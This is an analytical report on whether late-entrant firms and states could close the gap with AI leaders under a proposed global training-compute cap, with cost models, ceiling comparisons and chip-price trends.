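# Catching up under a global compute cap: could late-entrant states and firms close the gap with today's AI leaders?

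## What a global compute cap would limit, and what catching up would mean

A global compute cap is a proposed international rule that would set a maximum amount of computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most of its advocates want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work, before anyone knows how to control it. The cap would first constrain the firms and states at the frontier, because only they train models with that much computation.

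In this debate, a leader is a firm or state at the frontier when the cap begins, and a follower, or late entrant, is one that is not. Chips get cheaper every year, so a follower could in time afford a run of the largest permitted size, and the cap might then hold the leaders in place while followers catch up. Or the leaders might stay ahead, since a cap on computation does not take away their researchers, data, existing models or better methods. Whether followers could close the gap depends a good deal on which limit is meant and what counts as catching up.

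### Training compute and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the model on a batch of examples, measuring how wrong its output was, adjusting every parameter slightly, and repeating with the next batch. These steps consist of additions and multiplications, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). A model's training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training. FLOP/s, by contrast, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a data centre.

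Anyone who knows the hardware can calculate a training run's total compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for "sovereign AI" (AI that a country or organisation controls for itself), includes such a calculation. One training stage ran on 16 chips for 10,674 seconds, just under three hours, at a top speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 30 percent utilisation, which comes to 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. All the stages of the report's larger model together took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A rougher method, which needs no hardware records, is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. By this method, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

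Each step in these exponents is a factor of ten, so the differences are larger than they look. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used as the unit of AI computing capacity, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Which computation counts toward a model's total is partly a choice. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, proposes one set of accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. Further training of a finished model adds to its total. If developers distill a model, meaning they train it on the outputs of a stronger one, the stronger model's training compute counts too. Trial runs that people inspect and discard do not count. Under these rules, a follower could not report a distilled copy of a leader's model as a small model, and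 the copy would be above the ceiling if the leader's model was, however little computation the copying took. But a leader that made a thousand failed attempts would report the same total as a follower that made three, if their final runs were the same size.

### Why the proposals limit compute

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the main reason to limit training compute rather than capability, even though capability is what people fear. MIRI is a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Developers only learn what a model can do after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late. They can estimate training compute before the run begins, which also makes it hard to cross the limit by accident.

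In *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that software is easy to copy and move across borders, while AI chips are scarce and very hard to make, rather like enriched uranium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of the advanced logic. Inspectors can therefore track most of the world's new AI hardware by monitoring those few companies. This helps a late entrant if it holds the leaders to the cap, but the entrant has to buy from the same companies, and under Aguirre's plan member states would restrict sales of high-end chips to states that stay out.

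Training compute tracks capability only roughly, because better data and better algorithms produce a better model from the same number of operations. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. Researchers use "algorithmic efficiency" to mean how good a model one gets from a given amount of training compute, and "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If two developers both train up to the cap and one has methods twice as efficient, that developer has twice the effective compute. This is the most obvious way for a leader to stay ahead.

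### The proposed ceilings

No such cap is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as being at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and notes that they rely on technical mechanisms, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a full draft treaty from MIRI but acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still treated a compute regime as an option that governments might lose, and Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026) urged them to act.

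Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger scrutiny, not to forbid training. The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to register models above 10²⁶. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats thresholds as triggers for scrutiny.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four name a figure. Two of these are the MIRI draft and Aguirre's plan. The third, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), calls for a "pause button" for large training runs. The fourth, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets out a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

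| Proposal | Ceiling on one training run | Limit on speed | Level at which licensing or monitoring starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | none | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

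The second row is uncertain because two papers treat 10²⁵ differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict prohibition. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the stricter reading is probably the intended one.

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, and the two amount to different policies. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts a frontier training run at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which can only be approximate because developers publish little about the size of their runs. If that figure is roughly right, a cap of 10²⁷ would still let the leaders do a run three times larger, while MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would cut new runs to about a three-hundredth of their present scale. Even some models well behind the frontier in 2025 exceeded MIRI's cap. Scher and colleagues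 estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. But MIRI would let people keep using models from before the agreement, whatever their size, and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. A newcomer that trained up to the cap could therefore still be competing with an older and much larger model.

All of the ceilings are meant to be adjusted over time. In Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it given something like provable guarantees of safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by an expert panel, which would adjust the threshold when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. A falling ceiling would cost less for a late entrant to reach, but a rising one may increase faster than the entrant can add compute.

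### Limits on speed and on research

A cap on the size of one training run doesn't limit how many runs a developer may carry out, or how much computation it uses once the model is finished. Two of the proposals add a limit on speed. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, applies to the computation a model uses to produce its outputs, not directly to training. Koopmanschap and Barten list Miotti's 10¹⁹ FLOP/s simply as a limit on processing speed. If that limit applied to a training cluster, a developer might never get near the official cap on training compute, because 10,000 H100s would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A limit on the speed of each system also does little to equalize total capacity, because a leader with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many systems just under the limit.

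Advocates who use the term "global compute cap" without qualification nearly always mean a ceiling on the training compute of any single model, and this report uses it that way from here on. Other plans would restrict a developer's total research compute, including all the experiments that never become a product. ptd (2026) notes in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that such plans, including *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would often limit research to less than 20 percent of a developer's compute.

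### Who the late entrants are

China is the obvious example of a strong second state, and it is hardly a late entrant. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. But China is short of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, traced 15.7 million of them to named companies, and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China. Under the MIRI draft, China would also sit with the United States on the council that governs the agreement, so it would have a say in where the cap is set.

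Middle powers such as France, Japan, South Korea or Canada have money, electricity and universities, but each has much less computing capacity than the United States or China. They might pool what they have. Scher and colleagues think that if only those two countries stopped, the next closest actor would overtake them "likely in a couple of years". That guess assumes the leaders stand still while the follower is free to train at any scale, so it is at best an upper bound on how well such a group would do under a cap that applied to everyone.

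A well-funded new firm, particularly one that sets up in a leading country, can rent chips and hire people away from the leaders, and it faces the same law as they do. But it has no customers and no older models to fall back on. Under the MIRI draft, it would need advance approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, as would everyone else.

For poor states with little computing capacity, the money for a single training run is not the main obstacle at the lowest ceiling, since MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. Getting enough hardware is harder. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take 730 days to reach the ceiling. The practical question for such a state is usually whether it can use good models at all. Scher and colleagues offer access to AI infrastructure, for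 permitted uses, as an incentive to join.

### Four meanings of catching up

In the weakest sense, catching up means the follower can carry out a training run of the largest permitted size, as the leader can. A cap makes this easier almost by definition, because the maximum size stays fixed while chips improve.

Parity of quality means that the follower's best model is as good as the leader's. Equal budgets do not guarantee it, because methods and data differ, and a follower can also reach it without an equal budget. Anyone can match an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, by downloading it instead of training one.

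Parity of capacity means being able to run models on the same scale after training. Every answer a model gives takes computation, so an actor with more chips can serve more users or run more copies of the model on a problem at once. Economic and military power may depend more on this capacity than on the quality of a single model, and a cap on training does not limit it.

The last sense of catching up is parity of readiness, meaning that a follower could scale up as fast as the leader on the day the cap ends. The proposals treat the cap as temporary, though it could last 20 years under *A Narrow Path* and possibly decades under the proposal by Scher and colleagues. A follower would need chips, power stations and experienced staff, and probably also a stock of ideas that nobody was allowed to try at full size.

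Suppose the cap on training is 10²⁴ FLOP, a new firm owns 1,000 H100s and a leader owns 100,000. At full speed, the firm reaches the cap in about twelve days and the leader in under three hours. This difference matters little, since both can use the same amount of training compute. If their methods and data are also equally good, their models will be too. But the leader can run a hundred times as many copies of its model. And if the cap ends and both train models with 10²⁶ FLOP, the leader finishes in about twelve days and the firm in a little over three years.

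## How a fixed ceiling changes the gap between leaders and followers

Cheaper chips help a follower pay for the largest permitted training run, and better methods help it use that run well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates these two effects in a short formal model of how spending affects AI performance.

### How money turns into performance

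Suppose a developer spends i dollars on the computation for a training run. Price-performance, which Pilz and colleagues write as f_h, converts the dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then converts the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word of a text. Each year a dollar buys more operations, and a given number of operations yields a better model. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

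Falling costs let more actors afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and give each actor better performance for the same money (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already drawn this distinction for data. Better methods let more people train a useful model on a small dataset, and they also improve the models of those who have a large one.

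Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some useful "Capability X". As costs fall, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the large investor has moved on to something much better. If a leader spends ten times as much as a follower and the price of computation halves, both can buy twice as many operations, and the leader can still buy ten times as many as the follower.

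This version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from improvements, and nobody uses anyone else's models. The first two assumptions make catching up look easier than it is. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computation for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, which few others could match. Leading firms also keep many of their methods secret, and some design their own chips. The third assumption makes catching up look harder than it is, because followers can often download or rent a model they could never have trained.

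A leader that keeps adding compute does not necessarily pull further ahead in quality, because each additional operation improves a model by less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose budget never grows with one whose spending on computation rises 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The paper measures quality by loss, a model's error in predicting text, which falls in proportion to effective compute raised to the power of about −0.155. On these assumptions, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, although the ratio of compute keeps growing without limit. An older estimate of the exponent puts the peak at about ten years. The paper's data on models of a fixed size were inconclusive, and if anything the gap there looked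 constant or growing. Without a cap, then, followers may converge on the leaders by some measures, but only once diminishing returns outweigh the leaders' faster growth in compute.

### A ceiling on performance and a ceiling on compute

Pilz and colleagues discuss a ceiling on usefulness, where a better model eventually stops helping with some tasks. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress adds little. An app that responds to a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. There may also be technical ceilings, where a model has learned all it can from its data, though the only clear case they cite comes from a toy experiment.

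Once leaders reach a performance ceiling, lower costs no longer improve their performance but still help everyone below catch up, so the leaders slowly lose their advantage. By then, however, they may have locked in their customers or grown so large that nobody can match their prices. Even a tiny performance advantage may be worth a great deal in share trading or litigation, where the point is to beat an opponent.

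Pilz and colleagues did not model a legal cap. The closest they come is discussing developers who jointly pause after finding a dangerous capability. They warn that if the pause were long, the access effect would let more and more actors build dangerous models, and that preventing this might take global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

Adding a cap to their formula is this report's own extension. Call the largest permitted number of operations C. Then

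p = f_a(min(f_h(i), C))

Spending more on a training run buys more operations until the run reaches C, and none after that. Performance can still improve at the cap, because f_a can rise while C stays fixed. In training, a leader at the cap benefits from better methods but not from cheaper chips, while a follower below the cap benefits from both.

### Splitting the gap in two

If one treats algorithmic efficiency as a simple multiplier on compute, the gap between a leader and a follower is the product of two ratios:

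gap in effective compute = (leader's training compute ÷ follower's training compute) × (leader's algorithmic efficiency ÷ follower's algorithmic efficiency)

A cap drives the compute ratio towards 1, since the leader has to stop at C while the follower can keep growing until it reaches C. The cap does not directly affect the algorithmic ratio. A leader might even widen the algorithmic gap by using the money it saves on training to run more experiments.

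To see how long the compute ratio takes to reach 1, suppose a run at the ceiling costs $1 billion on the day the cap begins. A follower can spend $100 million on a run, a budget that never grows, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. These numbers are only illustrative. After t years the run costs $1 billion × 2^(−t/2.5), and the follower can afford it when this has fallen to $100 million. In general, with cost K, budget B and a price that halves every h years,

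years to afford the run = h × log₂(K ÷ B)

If chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a follower with a constant budget would need 2.5 × log₂(10), or 8.3, years to increase its compute tenfold. If its budget grew 30 percent a year, it would need a little over four years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the doubling time at 1.7 years since 2023, and at that rate a follower with a constant budget would need about 5.6 years.

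Now suppose that better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year, and that the follower adopts each method L years after the leader, a delay called the diffusion lag. The leader's methods are then 3^L times as efficient as the follower's, which is 1.7 times for a six-month lag and 9 times for a two-year lag. Multiplying the two ratios gives the whole gap.

| Years after the cap begins | Leader's compute ÷ follower's compute | Gap in effective compute, six-month lag | Gap in effective compute, two-year lag |
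|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17 | 90 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 8.7 | 45 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 23 |
| 8.3 and later | 1 | 1.7 | 9 |

Without the cap, if both budgets stayed flat, the compute ratio would stay at 10 and the gap at 17 or 90. If the leader's budget grew, the gap would widen. The cap removes a factor of ten in both columns, which is most of the gap for the follower with the short lag. For the follower two years behind, about half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) remains after the compute ratio reaches 1, and waiting longer does not reduce it.

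Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of the gap between leaders and followers comes from compute. They used the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to estimate how much of each score came from training compute, progress that every developer shared, the particular developer, and the particular model. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. This suggests that a cap would take away the leaders' most important advantage so far.

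I would not read that percentage as the share of the gap a cap would close. Compute dominated in their data partly because it varied so much. The top model of late 2024 and early 2025 used nearly 5,000 times as much as the top model of two years before. If a cap removed that variation, the remaining differences would decide who is ahead. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Some of that advantage may itself come from compute, because a distilled model benefits from its teacher's compute but looks efficient in these data. Aguirre's accounting rules would remove that part of the advantage.

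### A constant lag is a constant ratio

If progress triples effective compute every year, a follower that stays two years behind the leader trails it by a factor of nine, both in the first year of the cap and in the tenth. The ratio doesn't shrink as the technology matures unless progress slows or the lag shortens.

The gap depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. Peter Barnett of MIRI, in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that run from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, a six-month lag puts a follower behind by a factor of nearly 8, and a two-year lag by a factor of 3,600, more than it would ever have lost through a shortage of chips. At 1.5-fold, a two-year lag puts it behind by a factor of only 2.25. So a follower may well care more about how fast methods improve under a cap than about the price of chips.

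A cap might itself slow improvement in algorithms. Some methods pay off only in large training runs, so some apparent algorithmic progress may be a by-product of larger compute budgets. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two such changes account for 88 percent of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. They were the move from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If this pattern continues, a leader at the ceiling would run short of such gains, while a follower still increasing its compute towards the ceiling would keep making them.

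However, most methods do not take much computation to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many past innovations developers could have made under various caps and concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. The two findings are compatible, since one is about the computation needed to invent a method and the other is about the size of run at which the method helps.

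The lag itself depends partly on how fast the leader moves. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways, by its own research at a speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at

(v − a) ÷ δ

A follower never catches up as long as the leader advances faster than the follower could through its own research alone, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. If the leader slows below that rate, the follower eventually overtakes it.

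Gan wrote the model for a pause in all frontier development, but it can also be applied to methods under a cap if the gap is treated as the logarithm of the algorithmic ratio. Take a follower six months behind that gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader, which is close to Gan's illustrative case. If the cap halved the leader's pace and left the follower's own research unchanged, the gap would shrink to three-eighths of its size, and a 1.7-fold advantage in methods would become about 1.2-fold. If the cap halved both the leader's pace and the follower's own research, the advantage would only fall to 1.3-fold. A leader that stopped altogether would lose its lead after twelve months rather than six, because the follower would have to make the last part of the progress on its own. Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario, so they are not measurements of any real follower.

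Some plans would restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues would ban work on more efficient algorithms, partly to keep their compute ceiling effective. For late entrants, much depends on whether such a ban also covers adopting existing methods. In Gan's model, if both sides stop research and stop adopting new methods, the gap stays at its initial size. If a ban stopped new research but let followers learn what the leaders already knew, the gap would halve about every six and a half months at Gan's calibrated learning rate of 10.6 percent a month.

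### Why a follower cannot spend its way out

In today's market, a rich latecomer can make up for inefficient algorithms with more chips. If its algorithms are one-ninth as efficient as the leader's, it can train with nine times as many operations and get a model of about the same quality. This is wasteful, but a wealthy state might think it worth the money.

Under a cap, a follower can no longer make up for weaker methods by using more compute once the leader trains at the ceiling. At a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a follower whose methods lag by two years would need 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP to draw level, which would be illegal. It could at best match the leader's compute and end up with a worse model. A rich follower with weak methods may be worse off under the cap than without it, while a poor follower with good methods is better off, because nobody can outspend it on the training run itself.

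The follower could still spend more on things that a cap on training doesn't limit, such as hiring the leader's researchers, buying better data, or running its model for longer on each question, but the leader can do the same.

### How much a ninefold gap matters

The practical effect of a lead in effective compute depends on how much it improves performance. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by about 2.2. If that relation held for effective compute under a cap, the leader would answer about 68 percent of questions correctly when a follower two years behind answered half correctly. If the follower were only six months behind and answered half correctly, the leader would answer about 55 percent correctly.

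Over a longer period, the gap depends on what one measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Since nothing can be more than 100 percent right, this engineer will see less and less difference between the best model and a cheaper one. The other wants to hand over ever longer jobs. Jobs have no maximum length, so this engineer may always prefer the best model. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out that accuracy and job length can both depend on the same underlying error rate. If a job has many steps and each can fail, the length of job a model can finish is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate per step.

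Fogelson and colleagues considered a leader whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's. In that case, measures without an upper limit converge only if they rise more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Under a cap with a constant diffusion lag, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the followers' stays constant, so these measures only need to rise more slowly than log C to converge. This is because multiplying effective compute by nine always adds the same amount to its logarithm.

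One estimate is that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. If the leader has nine times as much compute as a follower, the follower then makes about 40 percent more errors. If the leader has 1.7 times as much, the follower makes about 9 percent more. As both improve, errors will become so rare that most users stop caring about a 40 percent difference. But with nine times the compute, the leader's agent can still finish jobs 1.4 times as long, however good both become. When a contract goes only to the best model, even a 9 percent difference may be enough for the leader to win every time.

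Whether followers effectively match leaders' quality under a cap depends on the use. A follower with a steady lag would probably get close enough for translating documents or answering patients' questions. It might not get close enough for military planning against an opponent with a better model, or for research where the longest tasks are the most valuable.

### Ceilings above, at and below the frontier

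Outsiders' estimates now put the frontier somewhere near 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶. The largest run in Epoch AI's public summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The LessWrong post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for an Anthropic model that is "probably Mythos 5". If the frontier is near 10²⁷, the ceilings that Aguirre and Miotti propose would be roughly at the frontier, no longer above it.

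MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs a million dollars. If cost rises in proportion to compute, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost a billion, so the worked example above is about right for a ceiling at the frontier. If compute prices halve every 2.5 years, a follower waits 8.3 years longer for each tenfold increase in the ceiling and 8.3 years less for each tenfold increase in its budget.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Cost of one run when the cap begins | Wait with $100 million per run | Wait with $10 million per run |
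|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | $10 billion | 16.6 years | 24.9 years |
| 10²⁷ | $1 billion | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |
| 10²⁶ | $100 million | none | 8.3 years |
| 10²⁵ | $10 million | none | none |
| 10²⁴ | $1 million | none | none |

A ceiling above the frontier has no effect at first. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the leaders would need about 17 months to reach a ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP. Until then, the compute ratio between them and a follower with a flat budget would keep growing, as it would without a cap. The ceiling starts to help the follower only after the leaders reach it, when the ratio is at its largest.

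If the cap is set at the current frontier, then from the first day leaders cannot add compute, and the ratio of their compute to followers' starts to fall. Followers may eventually train models as large as the leaders' existing ones without breaking the cap, so the gap they have to close is in methods and data.

If the ceiling is far below the frontier, at 10²⁴ FLOP, a follower with a few million dollars can afford the largest permitted run immediately, provided it can get access to the chips. The compute ratio among new models is then 1 from the start, and only methods and data separate leaders from followers. But the leaders may still be using older models trained with a thousand times more compute. If methods improve threefold a year, it would take 6.3 years before anyone could match such a model with a run at the ceiling, and a follower would need its diffusion lag on top of that. The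 lowest ceiling therefore lets in the most newcomers, but it also leaves them facing the largest advantage from older models for several years.

This assumes that the ceiling stays fixed, but under the proposals a regulator could lower it as algorithms improve. If the ceiling fell threefold a year, matching the improvement in algorithms, the cost of a run at the ceiling would fall almost fourfold a year. If such a run initially cost $1 billion, the follower with $100 million could afford one after only 1.7 years. But new models would stop improving, because the reductions in compute would cancel the gains in efficiency. The follower's disadvantage in methods would no longer become insignificant over time, and no newcomer would ever match a larger model that a leader had trained before the cap.

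## What it costs to reach the cap as chips get cheaper

The worked example above assumed that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs a billion dollars. Chip rental prices allow a check. If a developer rents all its chips, the bill for its final run is

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

with the chip's speed in operations per hour. In practice an H100 may manage half its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. That leaves 1.8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours. At a round price of $2 an hour it costs $1.1 million, close to MIRI's own estimate.

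Actual rental prices in the autumn of 2026 were higher than $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of transactions at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53.

| Ceiling | H100-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
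|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 556,000 | $1.1 million | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | 230 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.6 million | $11 million | $15 million | $20 million | 2,300 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 556 million | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion | 230,000 |

Engineering and the choice of chip can change these figures as much as several years of falling prices. At the 30 percent utilisation in the *Thomson* report, the largest run would cost $2.5 billion at the October transaction price. Newer chips would lower the cost. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, lists Nvidia's B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the same run would cost about $820 million on B200s if they also ran at half speed.

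The bottom row is the least realistic, because nobody can rent 230,000 chips at an hourly list price. A developer that wants that many has to sign a long contract, usually paying a quarter in advance, or build its own data centre. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs takes three to five billion dollars of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of power. If those GPUs were H100s, they would need about 230 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. So at the highest caps, a follower needs several times the price of the run up front, although it keeps the cluster and can later use it to serve customers.

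### How fast computation is getting cheaper

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the performance a dollar bought grew 49 percent a year after inflation, which gives the 1.7-year doubling time used earlier. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, so a follower waiting for a tenfold fall in price could wait about 4.5 to 7.5 years.

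Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Extrapolating the 49 percent assumes that new generations will keep arriving on a similar schedule.

Epoch AI calculates operations per dollar from the peak speeds on specification sheets and the price of the chip alone, without the server. For Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, it uses the price they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e performs about 2.5 times as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside customer would also have to pay Google's margin. Under a cap, this saving would mainly let Google run its trained models more cheaply than a follower that buys from Nvidia.

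Rental prices have not fallen as smoothly. In SemiAnalysis's index, which averages prices across cloud companies and gives the largest ones more weight, an H100 cost $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025. The price then stopped falling and was $2.80 in March 2026. The October transaction price of $2.74 comes from a different index, but it suggests that little changed over the summer either.

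The price of one-year chip rental contracts, which suit a developer planning a training run better than hourly rental, rose from $1.45–$2.00 an hour in December 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026. From February to April, SemiAnalysis listed H100s without a contract as sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices rose 40 percent and attributes this to surging use of Anthropic's Claude models and of open models, and to AI companies that raised large sums and then needed chips.

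By late November the market had reversed again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rental prices and the price of model-generated text moved in opposite directions during the year, although investors treat both as signs of demand for AI.

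H100 rental prices fell by a little over a fifth between the first quarter of 2025 and December, but a one-year contract signed in April 2026 cost more than one signed four months earlier. A follower could have avoided much of this increase by renting newer chips, if it could get them. Over a decade, these price swings probably matter less than the trend in the hardware, but they can easily delay a follower by a year.

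### What the final run leaves out

The formula gives the price of the computation in one successful training run. It leaves out the earlier costs of paying researchers and engineers, buying or cleaning data, and running experiments and failed runs, as well as the later cost of the computation that answers users' questions.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the development costs of four models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost, energy for 2 to 6 percent, and hardware, including the hardware used for experiments, for nearly all the rest. These are outsiders' estimates, and the models are old for this field. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars each and projects one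 to three billion per model for late 2027. That is less than the table's figure for 10²⁷ FLOP, perhaps because leaders train on newer chips that they own.

Staff would account for a much larger share of the total cost under a low cap. Suppose a follower employs 50 people at $300,000 a year each, which is modest for this field and comes to $15 million a year. At the October transaction price, that is ten times the cost of a run at 10²⁴ FLOP, about the cost of a run at 10²⁵, and one percent of the cost of a run at 10²⁷.

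Cheaper chips do not reduce the $15 million. If the price of computation falls tenfold, a follower's bill for one year and one run at 10²⁷ FLOP drops from about $1.5 billion to $170 million. At 10²⁵ it drops only from $30 million to about $17 million, and at 10²⁴ it hardly changes. The waiting times worked out earlier therefore apply best to high caps. Under a low cap, the main expense is a competent team and enough experiments to make the run worth doing, and a leader with more chips has an advantage there.

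Serving users costs even more. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each comes to $240 million, about 160 times the price of a training run at MIRI's ceiling. A small firm or a poor state could therefore afford to train the largest legal model but not to offer it to more than a small number of people.

### Export controls and China's supply of chips

So far this section has assumed that a follower with money can buy chips. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, along with the most advanced machines for making them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. In Epoch AI's price data, an H20 gave about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. The H20's performance per dollar barely changed between early 2024 and the autumn of 2025, by which time a buyer outside China could get about seven times as much from a GB300. Chinese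 firms that relied on the H20 therefore saw almost no fall in the price of computation over that period.

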